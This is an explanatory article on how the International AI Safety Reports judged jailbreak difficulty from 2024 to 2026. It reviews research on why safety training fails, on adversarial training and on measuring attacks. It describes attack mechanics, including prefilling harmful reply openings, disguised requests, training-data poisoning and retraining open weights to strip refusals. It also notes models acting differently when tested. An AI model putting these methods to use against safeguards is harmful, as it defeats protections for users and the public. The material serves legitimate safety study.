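# Jailbreak resistance and adversarial robustness in the International AI Safety Reports

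## The reports, jailbreaks and the defences against them

The International AI Safety Reports review scientific research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can carry out many kinds of task, such as the systems behind ChatGPT. They cover, among other things, how well companies can stop people from misusing these systems. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), found that attackers could get around such safeguards with low to moderate effort. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks designed to draw out harmful outputs had become more difficult, although users could still sometimes obtain such outputs. These findings leave open how much anyone should rely on the safeguards.

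### Who writes the reports, and under what rules

The series originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The UK, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to produce the report. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. A team of more than 30 people, chaired by Bengio and drawn mostly from universities and research institutes, wrote the 2026 edition. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provided the secretariat.

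Countries and bodies such as the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives technical feedback on the reports. The United States had a nominee on the panel for the 2025 edition but is not listed for 2026. Industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But the writers decide which comments to accept, and according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* web page, neither industry nor government influenced the content of the first edition.

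The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the founding rules. The reports must stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations. They must state where experts agree and present disagreement objectively. Because the field moves quickly, they may cite work that has not passed peer review. The Chair has the final say on wording, but panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government cited the practices of the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, as an inspiration. The detailed procedures covered only the interim report and the first full edition, but the 2026 edition kept the main terms. Its writing team had full discretion over content, and the text recommends no specific policies.

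The reports synthesise existing research, so the attack statistics in them normally come from other studies, quite often a developer's tests of its own product. The 2026 edition puts an asterisk next to any reference that was published by a for-profit AI company or has mostly company authors, and many of its references on safeguards have one.

Each full edition surveys capabilities, risks and risk management at length, using evidence up to a cut-off date (5 December 2024 for the first, the start of December 2025 for the second). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain in *First Key Update* that they issue Key Updates, shorter reports on selected developments, because the field changes faster than full editions appear. That first update, published in October 2025, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published a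 month later, is the one relevant to jailbreaks, with 17 pages on technical safeguards and risk management. Bengio also co-chairs a separate body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) covers that panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026.

### What counts as a jailbreak

The first edition distinguishes AI models from AI systems, either of which can contain safeguards. A model, such as GPT-4, is the mathematical core. A company builds a system, such as the ChatGPT app, by combining one or more models with other components.

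Safety training follows a model's initial pretraining and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. For example, a safety-trained model would normally refuse to answer "How do I hot-wire a car?", one of the milder questions that Bengio and colleagues use as examples in the 2026 edition. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, in this case the hot-wiring instructions. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain. It is more useful than a jailbreak that works for only one question, because someone who has it could also ask about alarms and immobilisers without starting again each time.

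Deciding when to refuse also takes judgement. A mechanic, or an owner who has lost the key, might ask the same thing, and refusing them makes the system less useful without preventing any theft. Making a model refuse more often therefore does not necessarily improve it.

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the system from its user's task. The user is typically the victim, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. The Second Key Update describes prompt injection more broadly, as giving a model specific inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. That description also covers jailbreaks, so the update's figures for prompt injection may not concern hidden instructions alone.

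Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone is trying to make it fail. The 2026 edition's glossary defines robustness more broadly, as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances. The narrower term matters because a system's behaviour with ordinary users is poor evidence of how it will behave against an attacker. A chatbot might refuse the car question from thousands of people who ask it plainly and still answer it for one person who spends an afternoon trying to get past the refusal.

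### The path of a request through a deployed system

Developers differ widely in which safeguards they use. The car question would take the following route through a commercial chatbot with a fairly full set of them.

The provider decides who may use the system before the question arrives. It can require an account, or restrict some models to approved customers. Under its safety framework, the South Korean company Naver can limit a system to authorised users where testing has identified a risk. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a stricter case. At the US government's request, OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to allow for assessments of its capabilities, then released it to the public on 9 July 2026. An ordinary account would normally be enough to use a general chatbot.

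An input classifier, which is a separate model or detector, then checks the question for harmful content or signs of an attack. If the classifier flags it, the system can block it before the main model produces anything. A question about hot-wiring a car might well pass. The additional safeguards that several developers introduced in 2025 targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a provider has less reason to use computing power and annoy customers to block questions about car theft.

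The model's response to the question depends on how the developer trained it. The developer chose what to leave out of the training data and used human ratings of sample answers to steer the model towards helpful and harmless behaviour. Most developers of leading models also use adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. Unless the developer filtered out the relevant material, the model can probably still explain how to hot-wire a car but has learned not to. A jailbreak gets a model to produce material it has learned to withhold. Further monitors can inspect the model's internal computations while it works, or its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before a final answer.

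If a jailbreak has worked up to this point and the model starts to explain the wiring, an output classifier checks the reply, and the system can stop or alter it before the user gets anything useful. This check arguably has one advantage over the input check, because an innocent-looking question may still lead to a recognisably harmful answer.

Providers can continue monitoring after an exchange ends by logging conversations and looking for patterns across them. They can also close accounts and train the next version of the model on attacks that got through. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 edition that some forms of misuse are hard to detect and that enforcement can get in the way of legitimate safety research.

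Defence-in-depth, which the reports also call layered safeguards, means using several defences together so that an attack must get past all of them. Layering can make attacks much less likely to succeed. If the input classifier, the model and the output classifier each let through one attack in ten, and their failures are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if whatever fools the input classifier also tends to fool the output classifier, the true figure could be closer to one in a hundred. An attacker may also use an adaptive attack, which is designed or adjusted against the particular defence in place. The Second Key Update cites research in which attacks built to break each layer defeated a layered system.

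The developer controls this whole sequence only while the model runs on computers it controls. If another company builds a product on a hosted model, the two may share the work of filtering and monitoring. The developer loses much more control if it publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, because anyone can then download the model and run it privately. Whatever the developer trained into the weights remains, but its account checks, both of its classifiers and its monitoring are gone unless the new operator installs replacements, which a person who wants the model for harmful purposes will not do.

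An attacker who has a model's weights has little need for a jailbreak, because further training on harmful examples can remove the model's refusals altogether. The Second Key Update cites studies in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse "unlearning", a technique for suppressing dangerous knowledge in a finished model. Keeping that knowledge out of the training data holds up better. The 2026 edition cites research in which this approach resisted harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also reduce useful abilities. A developer cannot recall published weights or make people adopt a corrected version.

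### Measuring attacks

Researchers describe the strength of these defences by the attack success rate and by the time, skill, money and access needed to find an attack that works. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed under a stated test, budget and grading rule.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Second Key Update reports that sophisticated attackers succeed within ten attempts around half the time, based on developers' figures for major models released between spring 2024 and summer 2025. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 50% chance of success in ten attempts then implies a *p* of about 0.067, so the same system would have a success rate of 7% for one attempt, 50% for ten and 99.9% for a hundred. Real attempts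 do not fit this formula exactly, because attackers learn from their failures, which improves their later chances, and some requests are much better protected than others, so extra attempts at those help less than the formula predicts.

Raw counts are even less informative. One research project crowd-sourced over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. This is good evidence that the models have many weaknesses, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of attempts.

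The success rate also doesn't determine how much time and effort an attack takes. With a 6.7% chance per attempt, an attacker needs about 15 attempts on average, which could take minutes if a script makes them or three working weeks if each requires a day of an expert's work. With a universal jailbreak, one person may do the work of finding it, and many others may then use it with almost no effort.

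It also matters who the attacker is and what access they have. In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues write that some evidence suggests circumventing safeguards is getting cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. Their main example is research in which as few as 250 malicious documents, planted in a model's training data, made the model misbehave in response to specific prompts. That attack requires a way into the training data. The result is serious for developers, but it doesn't show what a jailbreak costs someone who has only a chat window.

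The grading rule is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. A model might agree to answer the car question and then offer two vague sentences about steering columns. A grader who counts every non-refusal would record a success, while one who requires instructions that would start the car would record a failure. A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse, and the stricter grader will then find fewer successes than the lenient one in the same transcripts. If a developer switched from the first rule to the second between two releases, its reported success rate could fall even though the model had not changed.

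## What each edition said about jailbreaks, 2024 to 2026

The first two reports, in May 2024 and January 2025, said that getting around a model's safeguards took low to moderate effort. The November 2025 edition added that attacks were succeeding less often, and the February 2026 edition said that attacks had become more difficult. Neither withdrew the earlier finding. Most of the evidence for the change comes from one chart of developers' test results. The wording became more confident between November and February, although the chart stayed nearly the same.

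| Edition | Can attackers get around safeguards? | How difficult is it? | Main evidence | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Yes, typically | "Low to moderate effort" | Research on the weaknesses of adversarial training; jailbreaks that developers' own tests missed | Tests show whether a failure can happen, not how often it will; nobody can prove that current models are robust |
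| First full edition, January 2025 | Yes | Low to moderate effort | Research up to 5 December 2024 | Could draw on work without peer review |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | Yes, for many safeguards | No assessment | One cited study, on biological risk | Evidence on biological risk is "limited and contested" |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Yes, and sophisticated attackers do so routinely | Success rates falling slightly, but attacks perhaps getting cheaper relative to defences | Developers' figures on prompt injection; a public attack competition | No shared metrics; little testing under realistic conditions |
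| Second full edition, February 2026 | Yes: "sometimes" in the summary, "at a high rate" in the chapter | "More difficult" in the summary, falling success rates in the chapter | Nearly the same chart as in November | Little evidence from real-world use; slow progress against the worst attacks |

### What "low to moderate effort" rested on

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), covered systems at least as capable as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, the leading models of the time. Its main claim about jailbreaks is that developers use adversarial training, but adversaries can typically find other inputs that "reduce the effectiveness of safeguards with low to moderate effort". The claim appears in the executive summary and again at the start of the part on training. The word "typically" allows for exceptions, and an attacker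 can reduce a safeguard's effectiveness without defeating it.

The interim report describes adversarial training as a game of cat and mouse, in which attackers keep finding a way through because developers generally need an example of a failure before they can train it away. Developers can use software to generate more attacks for training, but they cannot search every possible input, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with length. If a model reads text in units (tokens) drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, for example, there are about 10^94 possible messages of just 20 tokens.

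Adversarial training can also have side effects. Image-recognition models trained to withstand attacks often do worse on ordinary images, and a developer may decide that the added robustness isn't worth the loss. In language models, adversarial training sometimes reduces robustness to kinds of attack it didn't include. Researchers had proposed refinements, such as training against disturbances to a model's internal states instead of its inputs, but that work was still preliminary in 2024.

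The discussion gives good reasons to expect that some attack will work, but no figure for the hours, money or attempts needed to find one. The best support for "low to moderate" effort is probably indirect. Developers seem to have missed jailbreaks in their chat systems during pre-release testing, and researchers first studied jailbreaks of modern chat models after ordinary users had found them. Ordinary users seldom have specialist training or much computing power, so the barrier cannot have been very high then. But this doesn't show how long those users took, or how many others tried and gave up.

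The interim report acknowledged that red-teaming can show whether a model can produce a harmful output, but not how often it would do so in real use or how much harm would follow. Developers did most of the red-teaming of leading systems themselves, and the field had not agreed on good practice. In theory, a mathematical proof of robustness would cover every possible attack, but no one could produce one for the models of the time.

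Before the 2026 edition, Bengio had already suggested layered safeguards, with several independent and overlapping defences. Bengio also described input and output filters, while noting that these were open to attack too. By the time of the 2026 edition, companies had gone further in putting layered safeguards into practice.

After eight more months of research, the first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, kept the estimate that jailbreaking takes low to moderate effort.

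### When the trend entered the reports

The First Key Update, published in October 2025, describes stronger safeguards at three companies but does not assess adversarial training or how hard attacks had become. Anthropic and OpenAI added protections to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help with weapons. Google DeepMind did so because it saw an early warning sign in its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These decisions show that the companies were more worried about misuse, but not that the new safeguards worked. In its passage on biological risk, the update states that "many current safeguards can be bypassed", citing one study.

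A month later, in November 2025, the Second Key Update added that the success rate of prompt injection attacks had been "falling slightly over time", although attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. It presented the decline as a development of 2025, and the 2026 edition again listed it among the changes since January 2025. The decline is secondary to the passage's main point, which is given in a heading that begins "Sophisticated attackers routinely find ways to elicit harmful behaviours".

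The update also credits researchers with improving adversarial training in 2025, both by generating attacks for training on a larger scale and by devising better training algorithms. It cites ten papers for this, but seven are dated 2024, so most of this research was already available when the first full edition came out with its estimate of low to moderate effort. These papers therefore explain little of why the assessment changed between January and November. They may have started to affect commercial models only in 2025, since developers need time to adopt new methods, but the update doesn't show that any particular method was used in a released model.

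The Second Key Update's figures on success rates were new. They go back to the public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025), which produced the 60,000 successful attacks. Anthropic cited that work in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes how the company tested the model, and the Second Key Update took its chart from the system card. Each point on the chart is the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts against one model, shortly after its release. The first full edition could not have used this evidence because its research cutoff was December 2024, before the competition paper existed.

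The models on the chart go back to April 2024, so some of the decline may have happened before January 2025, while the official estimate was still that jailbreaks took low to moderate effort. If so, part of what the later editions present as a change since the first report was a change in what anyone had measured. The overlap also makes it harder to say that safeguards improved at a particular moment, because it fits a gradual decline at least as well as a sudden improvement in 2025.

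The Second Key Update reports falling success rates for attacks and, on the same page, suggests that attacks are getting cheaper relative to defences. Both claims can be true, although they seem to conflict. If an attacker's costs triple over a year while the developer spends ten times as much on defence, attacks become harder in absolute terms but cheaper relative to defences. The claims also rest on different kinds of attack, prompt injection for the success rates and mainly the poisoning of training data for the costs. The 2026 chapter on technical safeguards does not repeat the suggestion about costs.

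The update identifies two gaps that affect any claim about a trend. Developers release models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or to collect systematic data on how well they work. There are also few shared metrics for tracking safeguards' performance over time. The chart avoids part of the second problem by using ten attempts throughout, but the attackers' skill, the kinds of harm they aim at and the rule for counting a success may still vary.

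### One chart, several wordings

In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that "attacks designed to elicit harmful outputs have become more difficult". They give this as an example of safeguards that are improving but have significant limitations, and add that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by fairly simple means. The chapter being summarized says, more narrowly, that the success rate of attacks on safeguards "has been falling, but remains relatively high".

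The chapter supports this with almost the same chart as the Second Key Update. The November version covers models released between April 2024 and July 2025, while the February version gives May 2024 to August 2025. Both captions name the same two sources, so the one-month shift may only reflect a difference in how the releases were dated. Both sources carry the asterisk that marks work from AI companies. The February chapter drops the word "slightly", which the November update used to describe the decline, and neither the chart nor its caption explains why.

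To show how much harder an attack has become, a lower success rate has to be converted into attempts or time. If the share of attacks that succeed within ten attempts falls from 90% to 50%, and every attempt has the same independent chance of working, that chance falls from about 21% to about 7%. The average number of attempts needed then rises from about five to about fifteen. At a minute each, the attack takes fifteen minutes instead of five, so it is three times as difficult, but most people would still call the effort low. The findings of 2024 and 2026 don't contradict each other, because the first was about how difficult attacks were and the second is about how that difficulty is changing.

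Working time would be a closer measure of what "difficult" usually means. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. That would support the executive summary's wording more directly than the chart does.

The kind of attack also changes between the chart and the summary. The chart shows prompt injection, and the title of the competition paper refers to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The executive summary describes attacks designed to draw out harmful outputs, which most readers would take to mean a user trying to talk a chatbot into producing something harmful. The change in wording is easy to miss because the Second Key Update defines prompt injection broadly enough to cover both. But a company could make its agents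 much better at ignoring instructions hidden in web pages without making its chatbot any better at refusing a determined user, or the other way round.

The 2026 edition offers some support for the claim about ordinary jailbreaks. It says in a table caption that many leading models now resist most well-known jailbreaking techniques, though it cites no study for this and adds that people keep finding new ones. In its discussion of biological and chemical risks, it says that safeguards against harmful uses "have improved over time but remain imperfect". That sentence cites research in which researchers got past filters, but none for the improvement. These passages give reason to think that old jailbreaks work less well than they did, but weaker evidence that new ones have become harder to find.

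Other statements in the safeguards chapter are much less encouraging than the summary. According to the chapter, attackers are "consistently able to develop new successful attacks" against leading models, and modern systems "remain persistently vulnerable". Progress on worst-case robustness, meaning how well a system withstands the most effective attack anyone can find, "has been slow". These findings are compatible with a falling attack success rate. If a developer blocks 90 out of 100 known attacks, the average success rate drops sharply, but someone who knows one of the remaining ten can still get through. The worst case matters more than the average for a universal jailbreak, because one person can find it and pass it on.

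### Whether the summaries go further than the chapters

The 2024 interim report used the same sentence in its summary and its chapter. Its weakness was that the discussion under that sentence explained why attacks succeed but did not measure the effort they take. The highlights of the Second Key Update also match its body fairly well. They mention both the decline and the remaining success rate, but leave out that the decline was slight.

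The gap between the executive summary and the chapter is wider in 2026. The summary's "more difficult" is a stronger and broader claim than the chapter's falling success rate for prompt injection. The remaining risk also sounds smaller in the summary, where users can "sometimes" obtain harmful outputs, than in the chapter, where attackers "still succeed at a high rate". Someone who read only the summary would think somewhat better of the safeguards than someone who read the chapter.

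It would be unfair to make too much of this, because the summary's statement is a short illustration, its first half is probably true, and the sentence that introduces it warns of significant limitations. The edition also does not present the change as a major finding. It opens with a list of seven notable developments since January 2025, and better resistance to jailbreaks is not among them. Two of the seven are related: companies had released models with additional safeguards after tests could not exclude serious misuse, and reliable testing before release had become harder.

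### Which systems the new claim covers

The executive summary names no systems, so the claim seems to apply to all general-purpose AI. The chart covers only major models for which developers had reported results, each tested soon after release, the latest of which came out in August 2025. It can't show how those models fared a year later, when attackers had had time to study them, or how later models compare.

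In the same list of updates that reports the falling success rate, Bengio and colleagues state that there are fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard models with published weights. The chapter on these models describes some new defences. OpenAI used several of them in its gpt-oss models of August 2025, and reported that versions deliberately retrained for harmful purposes still fell short of its threshold for high capability. That result concerns how much harm a model can help with once its safeguards are gone, not how hard the safeguards are to remove. The chapter cites other research in which retraining disabled them.

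The gap in ability between open-weight and closed models had also narrowed. The 2026 edition puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Even if leading commercial systems have become harder to attack, an attacker can turn to a downloadable model that is only slightly less capable. The estimate of low to moderate effort probably still holds for these models.

### What was kept, and what changed for other reasons

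The phrase "low to moderate effort" is not repeated in the main text of the Second Key Update, or in the executive summary or safeguards chapter of the 2026 edition. They describe a trend instead, without retracting the estimate or saying that it now applies to fewer systems. There is a case for dropping the phrase, since little measurement supported it, but the reader is no longer told how much effort an attack on a leading system takes.

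The broader finding did not change. The 2024 interim report stated that existing methods "have not reliably prevented even overtly harmful" outputs in real-world contexts. The 2026 safeguards chapter states that developers "still cannot fully prevent" systems from taking even well-known and overtly harmful actions, such as giving users instructions for crimes. "Fully" is perhaps a slightly higher standard than "reliably", which would make the later sentence the milder criticism, but the difference is small. The account of adversarial training also changed little. Developers still need examples of a failure to train against it, and attackers and developers continue to adapt to each other.

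The editions differ partly because the products themselves changed. The 2026 edition says that systems combining safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors are increasingly studied and deployed, whereas the interim report had mostly discussed such layers as available techniques. The 2026 edition counts this as progress since January 2025. The reports are more confident about the adoption of layered safeguards than about their effect. The Second Key Update claims that monitoring can prevent many potential harms, citing a trial of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's classifier safeguards, but it also cites the research in which attackers broke several layers.

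The scope of the reports also changed. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment alongside misuse, while the 2026 edition focused on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The narrower scope does little to explain the new assessment, because both editions covered misuse of leading models and the safeguards chapter still deals with general-purpose AI as a whole. It may have shifted attention from more common kinds of misuse to biological and chemical weapons, where a few large companies had added their strongest protections.

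The 2026 edition acknowledges limits that bear directly on its new claim. Developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real-world uses of AI. Many of the mitigations for biological and chemical risks have not been thoroughly tested. Red-teaming results depend on who takes part, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they are allowed and what tools the model can use, and some studies cast doubt on whether the results are reproducible. A comparison of success rates between two models is reliable only to the extent that the tests match, and the published chart gives few details that would let an outsider check whether they do.

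Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues discuss this mainly as a reason why dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release, but it could also affect jailbreak measurements. If a model refuses more readily when an input looks like a test, the measured success rate will understate what attackers can achieve in ordinary use. The 2026 edition does not estimate the size of this effect for jailbreaks, and it might be negligible.

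No third Key Update had appeared by the middle of 2026. The Australian government's page on the Second Key Update, revised on 1 June 2026, still describes that document as the second of two since January 2025. The February edition's conclusion calls current risk management techniques "improving but insufficient" and leaves open whether today's safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems.

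## The view that safety training cannot stop a determined attacker

According to the 2026 edition, attackers still consistently find new ways past leading models, even though fewer of their attempts succeed. Some researchers think this follows from the way developers train models, and that more of the same training won't change it. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued that jailbreaks "may be inherent to existing safety training methods". Their argument covers only training, so it leaves open whether external classifiers could stop the attacks, and whether a model could become so hard to attack that most people would give up.

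Wei and colleagues tested 28 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. Without an attack, GPT-4 answered one request and Claude answered none. For every request, at least one attack worked on each model. The researchers then tried the three best attacks on 317 new requests, and at least one of the three got an answer to 96% of them from GPT-4 and 99% from Claude. They counted any answer on the topic, accurate or not, so these figures measure how often refusals failed and are weak evidence of how useful the answers were.

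The results for Claude are perhaps the best evidence for the view. Claude v1.3 resisted every attack based on role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. It even refused a harmless question put in the same form, so the training had also made it somewhat less useful. Yet other attacks still got it to answer all 32 requests, so the training did not protect it from someone willing to try several kinds of attack.

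### Why refusals fail

One of the two causes Wei and colleagues proposed is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. If someone asks how to hot-wire a car, the training in following instructions favours an explanation and the safety training favours a refusal. An attacker tries to word the request so that the training in following instructions outweighs the safety training. The researchers point out that this conflict is built into the training objective. The objective for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, combines a reward for answers that people prefer with a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model and a term for predicting pretraining text. A larger model trained on the same objective would face the same trade-off.

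The other proposed cause is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers far fewer situations than pretraining, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form that its safety training never included, and answer it as it would any other. Greater ability can make this worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read some disguised requests, so attacks that used them failed, but GPT-4 could read them and sometimes complied. Wei and colleagues concluded that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

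A year later, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offered a third explanation, finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. On a test of 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time. Making its answers start with an apology and a refusal reduced that share to 2.1%, without any change to the model. Training that does little more than make those opening words likely can therefore produce a model that looks safe in ordinary tests.

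The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If safety training cuts the probability of the first token from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest at 0.9, the probability of the whole answer drops from 45% to 0.09%. But if an attack gets the model past the first token, the rest still follows 90% of the time. Qi and colleagues observed something like this in real models. When they fixed the opening of the answer to be harmful, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to more than 50%.

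Ordinary training methods give a model little reason to learn anything deeper. The sample responses that people write for training don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded or penalised for its own responses, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces harmful text after it, so it is rarely penalised for doing so.

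Qi and colleagues tested their explanation by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. Attacks that set the first five tokens of the answer then succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. The success rate of a different, automated attack fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests. The model became only slightly less useful, winning 49.5% of comparisons against a reference model on ordinary tasks, down from 51.8%. Shallow refusals therefore seem to be one cause of jailbreaks, but not the only one, since the automated attack still sometimes worked.

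### What later work confirms and revises

Researchers have not settled how much each cause contributes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two causes from *Jailbroken* as a prominent hypothesis and adds that the specific reasons for failure remain poorly understood. Wei and colleagues noted that they could confirm their ideas only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the details of their training.

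Tests on smaller and open models support the idea of mismatched generalisation fairly well. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, reported support for it from a test of only 70 prompts on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters and finds that the larger ones are not reliably more robust. This agrees with the claim that scale alone doesn't solve the problem, but leading commercial models are probably far larger than any of the seven. The study also found that the models' ranking changed with the definition of a successful attack.

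*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, found that fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working against three leading Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The institute generated hundreds of thousands of attack attempts from 7,826 harmful aims, and counted a success only if at least four of five judging models agreed. Most of the remaining successes came from automated attacks that kept adjusting to the model's responses. In 2023 Wei and colleagues had expected disguised requests to become a bigger problem as models learned to read more kinds of text. Developers seem to have largely solved this problem for the known disguises, at least in these models, perhaps because a model that can read a disguised request can also recognise it as harmful.

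But the institute also found that the models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure", and that robustness did not rise steadily from version to version. So the original examples are much more out of date than the conclusion that a persistent attacker eventually gets through.

Accounts of shallow refusals have changed less. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it cites the 2024 work of Qi and colleagues for this rather than a new survey of leading models. Its proposed method still intervenes early in the response, but replaces the stock refusal with an explicit assessment and a decision that governs the rest of the response. In the trained model, most of the effect of safety training appears during the assessment.

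### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The obvious remedy is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this idea its standard mathematical form, working with image-recognition systems:

min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an input, such as a photograph of a cat, and *y* is the correct answer, "cat". *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *L* is the loss, which is larger the worse the model's answer is. *δ* is the attacker's change to the input, and *S* is the set of allowed changes. E means the average over pairs of *x* and *y* drawn from the data. The inner maximum describes the attacker, who looks for the allowed change that raises the loss the most. The outer part describes the developer, who looks for the parameters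 that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible on average.

If the worst-case loss is close to zero for a given input, no permitted change to that input will fool the model, including changes nobody has thought of. But this holds only if the developer can find the maximum loss, or something close to it.

Searching for the most damaging change to an image is feasible when the changes are small. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker alter every pixel by up to a small fixed amount. Pixel values can vary almost continuously, so a computer can calculate which direction of change increases the model's loss, take a small step that way and repeat. The researchers ran this search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images, and the searches ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that much worse changes, if there were any, would be hard to find by similar methods.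 Training against this search also protected the models from a wide range of other attacks.

A good method for finding attacks did not make it easy to train models that resist them. The best model for handwritten digits kept an accuracy of more than 89% under the strongest attacks the researchers tried, but the one for small colour photographs kept only 46%.

Language makes both problems harder. Suppose *x* is the question about hot-wiring a car and *y* is a refusal. The permitted set *S* would have to include every text, of any length the model accepts, that amounts to the same harmful request, and nobody can write that set down. Similarity of wording can't define it, because two sentences can share hardly any words and ask for the same thing, while "How do I stop someone hot-wiring my car?" is close to the original wording and deserves an answer.

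The search is also much less efficient, because there is nothing halfway between two words. A calculation can suggest a direction of change, but the nearest real token may behave differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes automated searches of this kind as still unreliable. One well-known example uses 500 rounds of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to adjust 20 tokens. A developer repeating that for 10,000 training requests would need 2.56 billion queries, and would have to start again as the model changed.

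In practice, developers search only a subset *A* of *S*. The maximum loss over *A* cannot exceed the maximum over *S*, so the measured loss is a lower bound on the true worst case. Training can push the measured loss to zero while the true worst-case loss stays high.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that part of the problem also lies in the outer average. Training sets cover too little of the range of prompts people might write, they argue, so models remain vulnerable to simple rewordings. They use a second language model to generate a wider variety of likely prompts and responses, then train the model against attacks on them. This made their models substantially more robust than earlier methods did, although the training still doesn't cover every possible prompt.

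### Training against perturbed internal activations

Instead of searching through words, some researchers attack the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing a response. Activations vary continuously, like pixels, so the efficient search used for images works on them too. Many differently worded attacks may push the activations in similar directions, in which case training against one disturbance could protect against all of them.

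Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split a model into two parts. *f* turns the prompt *x* into activations, and *g* turns those activations into a response. Ordinary adversarial training changes *x*, but their method adds a disturbance *δ* to *f*(*x*), choosing the *δ* of limited size that makes a particular harmful response most likely. It then trains the model's parameters *θ* to minimise the loss *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *y*), so that the model gives the harmless response *y* despite the disturbance.

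They combined this with extra refusal training and with disturbances to the numerical form of the input, and tested it on Meta's Llama-3-8B. The average attack success rate across six kinds of test, including plain requests, fell from about 20% to 2%. The score on a broad knowledge test fell modestly, from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. But the extra refusal training alone cut the average success rate to 6% with no loss on the knowledge test, so the disturbances account for only the further drop from 6% to 2%.

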